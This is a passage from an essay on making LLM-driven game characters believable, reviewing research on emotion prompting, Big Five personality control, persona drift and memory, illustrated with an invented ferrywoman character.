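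The averages also suggest that some ratings are missing. Thirty whole-number ratings can average 4.80 or 4.83, but not 4.82. Nearly all of the averages would be possible with 28 ratings.

The published version and a later doctoral thesis, *Affective Systems* (Croissant, 2024), repeat the preprint's figures. The data are online, so another researcher could redo the analysis. Until someone does, the study is a promising result from one scene with an old model. Croissant and colleagues expected GPT-4 to benefit less from the extra step, and newer models may too, because they may take the character's feelings into account without it.

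Hong, Sun and Chen have since added more steps in *Third-Person Appraisal Agent*. One model infers an emotion from a text, and a second criticises the inference so that the first can improve it. Their work concerns how well models reason about emotions, so it can't show whether players would notice a difference in a character.

### Letting players infer the feeling

Croissant and colleagues noticed that the chain-of-emotion version of Chibitea tended to imply feelings that the version with memory named. The Chibitea with memory said "I'm shocked and hurt", while the chain-of-emotion Chibitea said "I... I never expected this". At the end of the conversation, the Chibitea with memory told the player "I love you deeply", while the chain-of-emotion Chibitea had a lot to say but found that "words fail me in this moment".

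Nobody tested whether this made the reactions seem more natural, but there is good reason to think it could. "I'm shocked and hurt" gives the player the result of an appraisal, while "I never expected this" gives part of the appraisal and leaves the player to work out the feeling. To do that, the player has to think of Chibitea as somebody who came to the café hoping for something.

A character that names its feelings can also sound as if it is giving a report. When the player asked how Chibitea felt, all three versions answered with "a mix of" two or three emotions. People sometimes talk like this, but rarely right after someone has left them.

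Suppose a player finds the nameplate of Ilse's lost boat downstream and brings it to her. She could answer, "I feel a mix of sadness and gratitude. Thank you for bringing me this." Or she could say, "Where was it? No, don't tell me. Put it in the shed, face down." Most players will understand from the second answer that she can't bear to look at the nameplate, even though she doesn't name an emotion.

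The two-step design makes this easier to write. Players never see the stored description, so the model can state plainly there that Ilse is grieving, and the instructions for the reply can tell it not to have her say so. If a line comes out wrong, the designer can check the description to see whether the model got the emotion wrong or only expressed it badly.

The risk is that players miss the feeling and decide that Ilse is rude. A designer can check for this with the multiple-choice emotion task by Gomes and colleagues, using the same stored descriptions in both versions and changing only the instruction about naming feelings. How often a character should name feelings also depends on the character, since a small child, for example, might well announce that he is sad.

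### Too agreeable to be upset

Croissant and colleagues gave Chibitea the aim of staying together, but in the scripted conversation the chain-of-emotion version gives up almost at once. It respects the player's decision in its first reply and puts the player's happiness first in its second, "even if it means letting go". The version with only memory asks to work things out and later offers to fight for the relationship. Letting go gracefully might suit a reserved and sensitive character, but it might also come from the model's training as a helpful assistant, which rarely involves arguing with a user's decision. The questionnaire had no statement about what Chibitea wanted, so its results don't show whether players noticed.

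Appraisal theory explains why constant agreeableness makes a character seem flat. When a character responds to both good and bad news with kindness and understanding, players can't tell from her emotions what she cares about. If a player confesses to sinking Ilse's last boat and she thanks him for his honesty, he will reasonably conclude that the boat didn't matter much to her, whatever her prompt contains about the debt.

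Some older experiments had similar results. Demeure and colleagues describe a card game from 2005 in which a computer-controlled opponent that showed only positive expressions seemed less human than one that also showed negative ones. They also cite a 1994 experiment in which people liked a face on a computer less when it had a negative expression than when it had a neutral one. A studio that adjusts its characters to be as likeable as possible could therefore remove some of the reactions that make them believable.

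ChatNPC has a less obvious form of the problem, because its emotions follow the player's. It encourages players who sound frustrated and celebrates with those who sound excited. This is pleasant in a companion, but Croissant and colleagues argue that a character needs emotions of its own. If Ilse worked like ChatNPC, she would cheer up when a player sounded cheerful, even if that player was stealing her oars.

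One possible remedy is for step 2 to ask first what the player's words mean for Ilse's boat and her debt, and then how she feels. Her prompt could also name something she won't forgive. To test the change, the designer could have players do her a favour in one scene and harm her in another, then check whether players see different emotions in the two scenes.

### Adding a voice and a face

A character with a voice and a face has more ways to show a feeling, and more ways to get it wrong. These are the believability ratings from the experiment by Demeure and colleagues, divided by how Greta expressed herself:

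| Greta's reaction | Speech only | Face and gestures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 3.19 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Gloating | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.84 |
| Frightened | 2.74 | 2.79 | 2.73 |

When Greta was sorry, using both face and speech worked better than using either alone. When she gloated or was frightened, adding a face to the speech didn't help. In speech alone, the gloating Greta was almost as believable as the sorry one, perhaps because viewers could take her words as teasing until they saw her face. The frightened Greta used nearly the same words as the sorry one, so the difference between their speech-only ratings (3.19 and 2.74) must come mostly from her tone of voice. Demeure and colleagues didn't test these last two comparisons separately, so they are only suggestive.

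Studies of characters driven by language models have found similar benefits and problems. The review *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025) describes a system by Sissler that combined GPT-3.5 with voice, gestures and facial expressions. Players found the characters more believable when the voice, gestures and expressions were synchronised, and felt that the characters were listening. The review also describes a study by Tonini in which people enjoyed talking to polite, emotionally engaging characters, but delays and poor memory spoiled the immersion.

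*EmojiVoice* (2025) tested a storyteller whose language model ended every reply with an emoji, which set the expression of the synthetic voice. One listener noticed that the voice laughed while describing a princess falling "deeper into addiction". The voice didn't match the words, even though the same model had chosen both the words and the emoji. A stored description of the character's feelings might prevent this if the game used it to guide the words, the voice and the face together. A chain-of-emotion design already creates this description before the model writes the line.

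The virtual reality interrogation showed that good speech isn't enough by itself. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance*, its developers put nearly all their effort into the characters' speech and thinking. Players gave mostly neutral answers when asked whether the characters could have and express emotions. Nobody tested that game with more expressive faces, or ChatNPC without the pauses and sighs it adds to its replies. Player studies of emotion with the models of 2025 and 2026 still seem to be rare, so a designer will have to test a character like Ilse with and without sighs to find out whether she needs them.

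## Making the character's personality recognisable

Ilse's fear rises with the wind and passes when it drops. Her personality, which shows in how bluntly she turns people away and how carefully she checks the ropes, stays the same throughout. Improving a character's emotions won't necessarily make their personality more recognisable, since players found Chibitea no warmer or more competent with the chain of emotion than without it.

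A character's "personality" can mean three things: the one the designer writes in the prompt, such as making Ilse cold; the one measured by having the model fill in a questionnaire as Ilse; and the one players perceive. Researchers often measure the second and draw conclusions about the third, because testing a model is easy and needs no players. But the questionnaire answers can describe Ilse as having little sympathy for others while her dialogue makes her seem warm to players, for example when she greets a traveller with "What a lovely evening! How can I help?"

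### From five numbers to a prompt

Most researchers describe the intended personality with the Big Five traits. The simplest method is to put a score for each trait in the prompt, as in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025). Given the resulting conversations, language models identified which of two characters had more of a trait at a rate well above chance. But the scores don't specify how a character with an agreeableness of 0.2 should speak, so that depends on the model.

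Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, spelled it out. They wrote two pieces of text for each trait at a low, medium and high level. One describes the character, mostly in adjectives, and the other gives directions for tone, word choice and punctuation. Here is how a designer might do the same for Ilse:

| Trait | Score | What she is like | How she talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (curiosity) | 0.3 | You like things done the usual way. | Talk about boats, weather and money. |
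| Conscientiousness (care and reliability) | 0.9 | You are careful and keep your word. | Give exact times and prices. |
| Extraversion (sociability) | 0.2 | You are quiet and happy alone. | Use one to three short sentences. |
| Agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) | 0.2 | You are blunt and slow to trust. | Don't apologise or soften a refusal. |
| Neuroticism (tendency to worry) | 0.6 | You worry, mostly about the river. | Mention what could go wrong. |

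If a traveller turns up with half the fare, Ilse might answer, "Then you can have half the river. Come back with the other four coins." If the designer raises her agreeableness to 0.8 and rewrites that row, she might instead say, "Half will do for now. Bring me the other four coins on market day."

Both replies are short and exact about the money, so her extraversion and conscientiousness seem the same in both. Her tone changes a little, but the main difference is what she decides to do about the fare. If the kinder reply were also three times as long, she would probably seem more outgoing too, and the designer couldn't tell which change players had noticed.

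### Giving the model a personality test

Klinkert, Buongiorno and Clark (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLMs to Emulate Realistic Human Personalities*, tested whether models could keep to a profile like this one. They used 20 profiles, each with five scores between 0 and 1 and a label such as "people-person" or "laissez-faire". They prompted the model to "pretend to be a human who responds in a way that matches" the scores. The model then rated how well each of the 50 statements in a standard questionnaire, such as "Get upset easily", described it, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). They sent each statement in a separate request and repeated the whole test 64 times for each profile.

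Ten statements measure each trait. After reversing the ratings for statements with the opposite meaning, the researchers added up the ten ratings and converted the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

trait score = (sum − 10) / 40

They then calculated how far the model's five scores were from each of the 20 profiles:

distance = √((O − O′)² + (C − C′)² + (E − E′)² + (A − A′)² + (N − N′)²)

Each letter is the initial of one of the five traits. Unmarked letters are the model's scores, and marked letters are the profile's. A test counted as correct if the nearest profile was the one in the prompt.

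For example, the laissez-faire profile is roughly (0.73, 0.15, 0.63, 0.53, 0.44). If a model with this profile in its prompt scores (0.70, 0.30, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45), its scores are 0.16 away from the target and 0.40 from the people-person profile. The test counts as correct if none of the other 18 profiles is closer than 0.16.

| Model | Correct profile |
|---|---|
| Flan-XL and Flan-XXL | 5.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 6.3% |
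| Dolphin-2.7-Mixtral | 7.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.9% |
| GPT-4 | 74.0% |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did far better than the other models. Flan-XXL scored 5%, the same as guessing would give, because it sounded like the helpful "prosocial" profile whatever its prompt contained.

The study shows that a prompt can control a model's answers to a questionnaire. No player judged any of these characters, so it provides no evidence about whether they are believable. The researchers' university, SMU, nevertheless announced that GPT-4 can create "believable" characters. The announcement also put the earlier models below 18%, although the paper gives 31.9% for GPT-3.5.

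The task is also close to translating a score into an answer. A model given a neuroticism of 0.44 can produce the expected answer, about 3, if it classifies "Get upset easily" as a statement about neuroticism. It could do this even if it were unable to write any dialogue for a calm character.

Klinkert and colleagues also compared the models with people who had taken the same questionnaire online. For two pleasant profiles, all of GPT-4's results fell within the range of people who matched the profile, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 100% alignment. Only 9% did for the antisocial profile, 20% for the narcissistic one and 19% for laissez-faire, which is very low in conscientiousness. GPT-4's training as a considerate, diligent assistant may partly explain these low shares, although 98% of its results were within range for the avoidant profile, which is just as unlike an assistant.

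Later models can do well on such tests. Rahman and Desai gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, every combination of low, medium and high on the five traits, and 92.3% of its trait scores fell in the intended third of the scale. All the scores that missed were for traits that should have been medium. The 92.3% isn't directly comparable with the 74%, because hitting one of three bands is easier than matching one of 20 profiles.

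*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that some older models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which people rarely do. The scoring reverses one of the two answers, so they cancel out, and the model appears to have a moderate personality when it only tends to agree with statements.

Even when a model answers personality questionnaires consistently, its behaviour may not match its answers. In *The Personality Illusion*, assigning a persona changed models' questionnaire answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what they did. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too. This is a good reason to write "don't soften a refusal" in Ilse's prompt instead of relying on a low agreeableness score.

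### What people notice

The most direct evidence comes from *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which 500 people each talked to a GPT-4o chatbot and then rated its personality traits. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the traits the chatbots reported on questionnaires. So even if the model's questionnaire answers as Ilse match her prompt perfectly, players may see a different personality in her.

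Some traits seem easier to convey than others. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rated the traits that characters expressed in dialogue, and prompts for neuroticism and openness had the clearest effects. Prompts for agreeableness and conscientiousness had less effect, perhaps because the models playing the characters were agreeable and conscientious by default. Players might notice different traits than the language model did.

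People also infer traits that the designer didn't intend to convey. In *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025), 63 people played a drawing game with a robot that tried to guess what they were drawing. The robot's lines were generated by Vicuna, a 2023 language model, which was prompted to be either agreeable or disagreeable. On a seven-point scale, people rated the agreeable robot 4.70 for agreeableness and the disagreeable one 2.70. The researchers had set out to change only agreeableness, but the gap in emotional stability was almost as large, at 5.33 for the agreeable robot and 3.45 for the disagreeable one.

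The disagreeable robot also pulled angry faces and covered its face with its hand after a wrong guess, which could explain some of this. It can't explain all of it, because 66 other people who read a text conversation with one of the two personalities also found the disagreeable one less stable. They found it less conscientious too, a difference that did not appear among people who played with the robot. So a player who meets a blunt Ilse may decide that she is also unstable or unreliable. If her reliability matters even more than her bluntness, the story should give her an early chance to keep a promise.

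People liked the rude, disagreeable robot much less than the agreeable one (2.48 out of 5, compared with 3.80). They still spent about 17 minutes with it and 15 and a half with the agreeable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When a trait becomes a caricature

If players don't notice a character's trait, the obvious remedy is to make it stronger. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) measured the possible drawbacks of this in *FATE-5*. They gave pairs of language-model characters random Big Five profiles and had them discuss topics chosen to bring out one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Fifty-nine people read the conversations, picked the character with more of the trait and rated how natural the dialogue was. All the characters used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

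| Method | Picked the right character | Naturalness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Steering pushes the model's internal calculations in a direction associated with the trait. It made the dialogue sound far less natural, and its five-point advantage in recognition could easily be chance, given roughly 200 judgements per method. FATE-5, the researchers' own method, trains the model to express the profile and then trains it again to sound natural. It avoided most of the loss in naturalness, but people still found plain prompting the most natural, while three language models used as judges ranked FATE-5 first.

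Guessing would be right half the time, so 73% is a modest result for plain prompting. But some of the random profiles must have been nearly equal on the trait in question, and nobody could be expected to tell those apart.

A caricature can therefore look successful in ratings that measure only whether players recognise the trait. Interviews can reveal the problem more directly. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants read descriptions of invented people and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them. One participant found a description believable but "too stereotypical to be human crafted". A person had written it, so stereotypes are an unreliable sign of AI, but the same complaint about Ilse would matter just as much.

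A moderate personality may also be more pleasant. Rahman and Desai had 150 people plan a day in New York with one of three versions of a GPT-4o assistant, with all five personality traits set low, medium or high. The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six measures, including enjoyment and trust, and higher than the high one on intelligence and likeability. This is weak guidance for games, because the low version combined coldness, carelessness and anxiety, and people want different things from a travel assistant than from a villain. The researchers checked the personalities by giving the model questionnaires, so the study doesn't show which traits the participants noticed.

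### Showing a trait through choices

In an example from Klinkert and colleagues' detective game, *Dark Shadows*, the player asks a groundskeeper called Tommy where he was on the night a woman disappeared. With the obsessive-compulsive profile, his answer ends with a description of "his compulsive need for order and precision". With the laissez-faire profile, he says he might have taken a nap on a bench. The first answer names Tommy's trait, whereas the second leaves the player to infer it from his behaviour.

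Players may correctly name a character's personality even if its traits appear only as labels. But when an interviewer asks for an example of something the character did, they will probably only be able to repeat the label.

Tarigan, Wijaya and colleagues gave personality a role in decisions as well as speech. In *An LLM-Based Behavior Agent with Natural Language Personality Control* (2025), they describe *Rudantara*, a prototype role-playing game in which a companion fights beside the player. The player sets the companion's Big Five traits with sliders. During a fight, the game sends these to Google's Gemini Pro along with recent events and both fighters' health, and the model chooses one of seven actions. The researchers tried four personalities and counted the choices, leaving out those to regroup with the player:

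| Companion | O | C | E | A | N | Attacks | Protects the player | Seeks protection or flees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Leader | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Rogue | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Wildcard | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45% | 33% | 22% |

The Rogue hardly ever helps anyone, and most players would probably notice. The Protector is less convincing, because the Leader protects the player more often. But the Protector always does so by drawing the enemies' attacks onto itself, while the Leader more often lures the enemies away. Their lines differ too, with the Protector advising the player to stay back and the Leader suggesting what to do next.

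Tarigan and colleagues tested the companion with eight experienced players and concluded that its behaviour matched its personality. The test can't show this, because the researchers had explained the traits to the players beforehand and none of the six questions was about personality. A better test would hide the sliders and have players describe the companion after a few fights.

When Gemini took too long to respond, the game's companion followed the player or attacked a nearby enemy, whatever its traits, so the Protector and the Rogue could behave identically. This problem affects any character whose personality depends on a slow model.

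A trust game shows players a character's choices more clearly. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 42 people played with five GPT-4o characters, each with one dominant trait. In every round, the player and a character talked freely, then separately decided whether to cooperate or betray the other. Between rounds, GPT-4o generated the character's reflections on what had happened. After repeated betrayals, an agreeable character would reflect on the broken trust and adjust how it cooperated, while a neurotic one would grow more anxious. However, the study was designed to measure the players' own personalities, not how they saw the characters'.

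### Sliding back into the assistant

Characters that run on the same model can also all sound like the polite, thorough and encouraging assistant that companies train it to be. *Shachi* (2025) describes two measures by Cheng and colleagues that distinguish this failure from caricature. One tests whether a simulated person can be told apart from the model's default persona, and the other tests how much the model exaggerates that person's typical features. A character can fail both tests, for example a sailor who talks like an assistant and mentions boats in every sentence.

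If characters share a voice, players would give them similar trait scores even when their prompts are very different. A designer can also mix unlabelled lines from three characters (Ilse, the harbour clerk and a smuggler) and ask players to sort the lines by speaker. Players who get only about a third right are doing no better than guessing.

A character's personality may become less distinct over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the other speaker interviewed the character about itself, and in the rest they asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as a shortbread recipe or a trip to Lyon. As the conversations went on, the characters' Big Five personality scores moved away from their intended values and towards those of the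 same model with no character, especially during the tasks.

A likely explanation for this pattern is that the character prompt stays the same length while the conversation history grows, so the model has more and more helpful answers to imitate. Lack of space doesn't explain it, since even the longest conversation fitted easily into the models' input. The pattern is a problem for games, where players often use characters mainly as a source of information. Fifty questions about prices and directions could weaken Ilse's personality more than fifty about her life.

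A language model produced these scores, so nobody knows when a player would have noticed. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may stay in character longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. But HAL 9000 is famous, and *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models play well-known characters worse when the prompt leaves out their names, so an original character like Ilse lacks the help that a famous name gives.

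Drift can also lead away from the assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined models with no character to play and found that they stayed close to this usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A player who tells Ilse his troubles might therefore change her differently from one who keeps asking for directions, though nobody seems to have tested this with game characters.

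*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to detect drift during a conversation. Before each turn, the program copies the conversation, adds a fixed question about the character, and sends the copy to the model. It then compares the answer with the one from the start. Because the question appears only in the copy, it can't influence the real conversation. For Ilse, the question could be "Would you take a stranger across on a promise to pay?" If she refuses at the start but agrees in round 60, and nothing in the story explains the change, she has drifted. Her answer is only what the model reports about her, so it's worth also showing players a passage from early in the conversation and one from late, with the names removed, and asking whether the same woman is speaking.

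## Giving the character goals, memory and a continuing story

A player can meet Ilse ten times, find her equally blunt each time and still have no idea what she wants. That matters because, according to Poivet and colleagues, players judge how intelligent and believable an NPC is by working out its purpose and seeing how well it pursues that purpose. If Ilse's character prompt includes "You want to pay off your debt", the model has something to mention, but players need to see the debt affect what she does.

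Suppose Ilse owes the lender forty coins by market day and has only thirty. A traveller asks about the ferry, and she answers, then asks whether he knows anyone who buys rope. He hadn't mentioned rope, so the question must come from some concern of her own. He offers her ten coins to take a sealed crate across after dark. "That's the rest of what I owe," she says. "But if the patrol finds it, I lose the boat. No." Her refusal shows the player that she wants to keep the boat even more than she wants to be rid of the lender. If she has paid the lender by the next visit, she might let a child ride free and grumble about the weather instead of money. A player who remembers the first conversation can work out why she has changed.

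To write these lines, the model needs information about how much she owes, when the debt is due, what stands in her way, and what she won't do for the money. The game also has to update this information when her situation changes, or she will still be trying to sell rope a month after paying her debt.

### A new episode every day

In *Fictional Worlds, Real Connections*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested characters whose lives moved on in this way, judging their believability by emotion, personality and motivation. The participants were fans of an unreleased shooter, called DE in the paper. Their server on the chat platform Discord had 97,841 members, but only 100 to 200 were active. For several months, members had been able to talk there to Jerry, a GPT-3 chatbot presented as a traveller in the metaverse, who had no story.

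In November 2022, the researchers introduced David, a doctor who runs away after discovering that his employer is secretly working on mind control. In February 2023, they added Catherine, a hacker who has been under mind control and wants revenge on Domain, the company responsible.

Each day, the character posted an illustrated episode in a story channel and, after a short warm-up, a choice. When Catherine shot David, for example, he had to decide whether to keep trusting her. Players discussed the choice with him in a chat channel and voted by clicking an emoji, and the next episode followed the winning option. The writers planned every branch in advance, so GPT-3 generated the conversations but not the plot.

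For each reply, the program sent GPT-3 a prompt with three parts:

| Part | What it contained | What it might contain for Ilse |
|---|---|---|
| Character prompt | Who the character is | You are Ilse, a ferrywoman of fifty. You use few words. |
| Live story prompt | What has happened and what the character now faces | You owe forty coins by market day. Last night someone cut your mooring rope. |
| Dialogue history | The last five rounds of conversation | The traveller's offer about the crate, and your answer |

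The live story prompt grew as the story went on, and it probably did the most to make the characters change. One player thought Catherine sounded like a robot at first and became more human over the following days. *Talk with Hybrid Agents* (Sun, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers the same study, explains that Catherine's early prompts contained nothing about her personal struggles. The dialogue history was very short, so anything a player told Catherine was gone from the model's input after five more rounds unless the writers had made it part of the story.

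Both characters drew a lot of conversation:

| | David | Catherine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the event | 6 days | 4 days |
| Messages | 31,278 | 20,767 |
| People who talked to the character | 1,049 | 907 |
| People who sent more than ten messages | 287 (27%) | 317 (35%) |
| Average votes per day | 206 | 222 |
| Share of the server's messages | 30% | 89% |

Catherine and David each drew about 5,200 messages a day, so her 89% share of the server's messages doesn't show that she attracted more conversation than he did. David's event coincided with a public test of the game, when people had plenty else to discuss. If the percentages and the counts cover the same messages, those on the rest of the server fell from about 12,000 a day during his event to about 640 during hers. Sun and colleagues give no counts for Jerry, so these figures can't show whether a character with a story attracts more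 conversation than one without.

### Catherine against Jerry

For the comparison, the researchers surveyed 15 of the server's most active members. Before Catherine's event, they talked to Jerry and filled in a questionnaire about him. After the event, they answered the same questions about Catherine, plus two about the story. The questionnaire measured believability with one statement for each criterion, such as "I can feel that X has motivations and goals".

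Catherine scored higher than Jerry on all three statements and on wanting to keep talking to the character. Her largest leads were in emotion and engagement. Jerry scored slightly higher for consistency, satisfaction, usefulness and entertainment. This is weak evidence that raters weren't just enthusiastic about Catherine in general, since that should have raised her scores on those measures too. But the paper shows the scores only in a chart, and it describes her lead in emotion and engagement as significant without reporting a significance test. With only 15 raters, Jerry's small leads may be due to chance.

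Eight of the 15 players also gave interviews of about 40 minutes. The interviews are more informative than the ratings because players described particular moments that impressed them.

#### Turning down a date

Several players found Catherine more realistic and autonomous because she resisted them. One player asked her on a date, and she declined. Another interviewee, a moderator on the server, was surprised that she could refuse to fetch David, and concluded that "she knows what she wants to do, and I can't force her". Some of these players had only read her refusals to other people, so in a single-player game Ilse might need to refuse somebody where the player can hear it.

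Sun argues in the thesis that believability depends on perceived autonomy, including disobedience, as well as on consistency and friendliness. A refusal at least shows something the character doesn't want.

However, *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) describes how even an ordinary AI system with no character can give an impression of self-determination by writing that it "cannot agree" with certain people. Catherine could have turned down the date because she was busy with her revenge, or because GPT-3's training made it cautious about romance. A designer can tell the difference by changing the character's situation. If Ilse refuses the sealed crate when patrols are searching boats, and still refuses it when the river is unguarded and the crate contains only turnips, her refusal probably has little to do with concern for her boat.

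A refusal can also depend on what the player does. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026), a study set in a campus game, one character's prompt contains a favourability score that starts at 20. The model changes the score after every message, usually by between −5 and 15 points, and the character agrees to become the player's project partner only when it reaches 100. Persuading the character therefore usually takes at least six messages. Players can probably earn the points with compliments, since one of the sample messages is "You look so beautiful!" For Ilse, it would be better if the score rose when a player did something about her debt or her boat.

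#### Worrying about David

Catherine regards David as a big brother. When one player claimed to have kidnapped him, she eventually gave away her location while expressing concern for him. Domain is watching her, so she had good reason to keep her location secret, and she appeared to put David's safety before her own by revealing it. Another player contrasted her with Jerry, who seemed to be "a loner" with no family to talk about and no emotions.

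This could also be the old problem of models being too agreeable. A clever hacker would presumably ask for proof before telling a stranger where she was. To find out whether David mattered, the designer could repeat the threat with a person Catherine had never heard of. If she gave up her location just as quickly, the designer would learn that she was easily pressured, but little about whom she loved.

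#### The boss who didn't exist

When players asked David who ran the institute where he had worked, GPT-3 made up the name Gustav Weiz. It made up other names, but players kept using this one and asking for more details, which David supplied. The team then added Gustav to David's prompt and rewrote the ending so that Gustav shuts down the mind-control project and warns David to keep quiet.

GPT-3 had only five rounds of history, so it could easily have given a different name the next day. According to the researchers, this name came up most often because players kept using it, so for a while the players were remembering it for David. That wouldn't work in a single-player game. If Ilse invents a brother called Tomas, the game has to save the name or she will probably call him something else next week. Somebody also has to decide which inventions to keep, because not all of them are as harmless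 as a brother. A bridge half a mile upstream, for example, would leave her without customers.

#### The answers that repeated themselves

After David's inventions, the team gave Catherine fixed replies to a list of questions. When a player's question closely matched one of them, such as a request for information about Domain, the program sent the prepared reply instead of calling GPT-3. This saved money and kept the basic facts of the world the same for everyone.

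But players noticed the repetition. One recalled that the character often answered "It's a blind spot for me", and another saw contradictions between her statements. A third complained that she claimed not to know a programming language, which is odd for a hacker. Two interviewees preferred David's more open answers, although he, unlike her, had made things up.

Sun and colleagues blame the fixed replies and the tight control over the story, and recommend avoiding fixed replies. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the contradictions may have come from GPT-3 itself, and nobody tested Catherine without the fixed replies. A compromise would be to store the facts and let the model phrase them, so that Ilse always charges four coins but can word the price differently.

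### What else could explain her lead?

The story may well have made Catherine more believable, but the study didn't isolate its effect from other changes. Catherine was new, while players already knew Jerry, and she also had illustrations, a daily vote, a different personality and a different prompt. All the raters scored her after Jerry, just after an event that had dominated the server. The researchers chose the 15 raters, fewer than 2% of the people who talked to her, because they were so active. Three of the nine authors worked at the company rct.ai, and the event also promoted the game's characters.

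The votes may have mattered less than they seem to have. Some interviewees weren't sure how they had influenced Catherine, which is understandable given that about 220 people voted each day. In a single-player game, one player's decision can determine what happens next, and the character can refer to that decision.

In a clearer test, all players would read the same daily episodes, but only half would talk to a Catherine whose prompt included the live story. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would then come from what she said rather than from what they had read. GPT-3 is also very old, and a current model would probably make much better use of the same story.

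### Memory, reflection and planning

Catherine's writers had to add new events to her prompt by hand. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used a program to do this for 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town like the game *The Sims*. The paper used the ChatGPT of the time, so its results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have built many successors to the design.

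Each character has a memory stream, a plain-language record of everything it has experienced. The record soon becomes too long to use in full, so the program scores each memory for how recent, important and relevant it is, then adds the scores. Here is how that might work when a player asks Ilse, "Will you lend me your boat?"

| Memory | Recent | Important | Relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
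| A man in a hurry lost my boat last spring. | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| A traveller praised my knots this morning. | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| I had smoked eel for lunch. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The memory of the lost boat scores highest although it is the oldest, so it goes into the model's input and can give her a reason to refuse.

In a step called reflection, the model draws general conclusions from these memories and adds them to the record. For example, Maria had often talked to Wolfgang, but without reflection she didn't know what to get him for his birthday. With reflection, she suggested something related to composing music. The model also writes a plan for the character's day, breaks it into smaller actions and revises it when something unexpected happens.

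#### Taking the parts away

To test these components, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of simulated life, asking what they knew about themselves, what they remembered, what they planned, how they would react to events and what they had concluded about other people. They then generated three more sets of answers with some components switched off, and paid online workers to write a fifth set in the characters' voices. One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked the five sets by believability.

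The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank players. The last column below assumes TrueSkill's default settings:

| Who or what produced the answers | Rating | Chance that the full system ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Online workers | 22.95 | 88% |
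| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Park and colleagues describe the gap between top and bottom as eight standard deviations. That figure isn't comparable with the effect size d that researchers use to plan a player test, because TrueSkill's standard deviations measure uncertainty about a rating and shrink as more people take part.

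Memory of past events made the biggest difference, adding 4.43 points. Reflection added 3.01 and planning only 1.24. The planning figure may understate how much planning helps a character seem to have aims, because the raters judged answers to questions, few of which were about plans, and a plan shows mainly in what a character does. Planning might have a larger effect in a test where players watched Ilse prepare for market day.

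The raters could also read the character's whole memory, so they could check its answers. A version without memories had no information about who was running for mayor. The ranking therefore shows that memory helps a character answer questions about its life, but it is weaker evidence that the character will seem alive to a player who can't see its memories. In the break-up game, memory did seem to help players feel that the character was reacting to them. The ranking also doesn't mean that the system can beat professional writers, since Park and colleagues used the online workers only as a basic standard.

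#### A party and its guests

The best example of motivation in Smallville began when the researchers gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days she invited people, collected supplies and got help decorating the café. Twelve other characters heard about the party, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three had other commitments. One of them, a painter named Rajiv, said he was busy with an upcoming show. From this, a player could learn what he cares about. The other four said they were interested but never made plans to go.

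Some of the mistakes would badly damage a game character. Tom intended to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there would be a party, because the program had retrieved only one of the two memories he needed. Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the man who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*.

Isabella also "rarely said no". Other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event for her party, and she agreed, although neither suited her. Later she said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training made the characters too cooperative. Memory could make this worse, because the model may treat a stored polite answer as a fact about the character. If Ilse politely agrees that smuggling sounds exciting, she may be looking for smuggling work a week later. The designer could protect a few aims by keeping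 them in the character prompt, where no conversation can change them.

### What newer studies have added

Long-term memory is still uncommon. Mian and colleagues found it in 31% of the 42 papers they analysed and reflection in 38%. Seventeen papers combined a language model with a planner, but that design usually helps characters complete tasks in an open world rather than hold a conversation.

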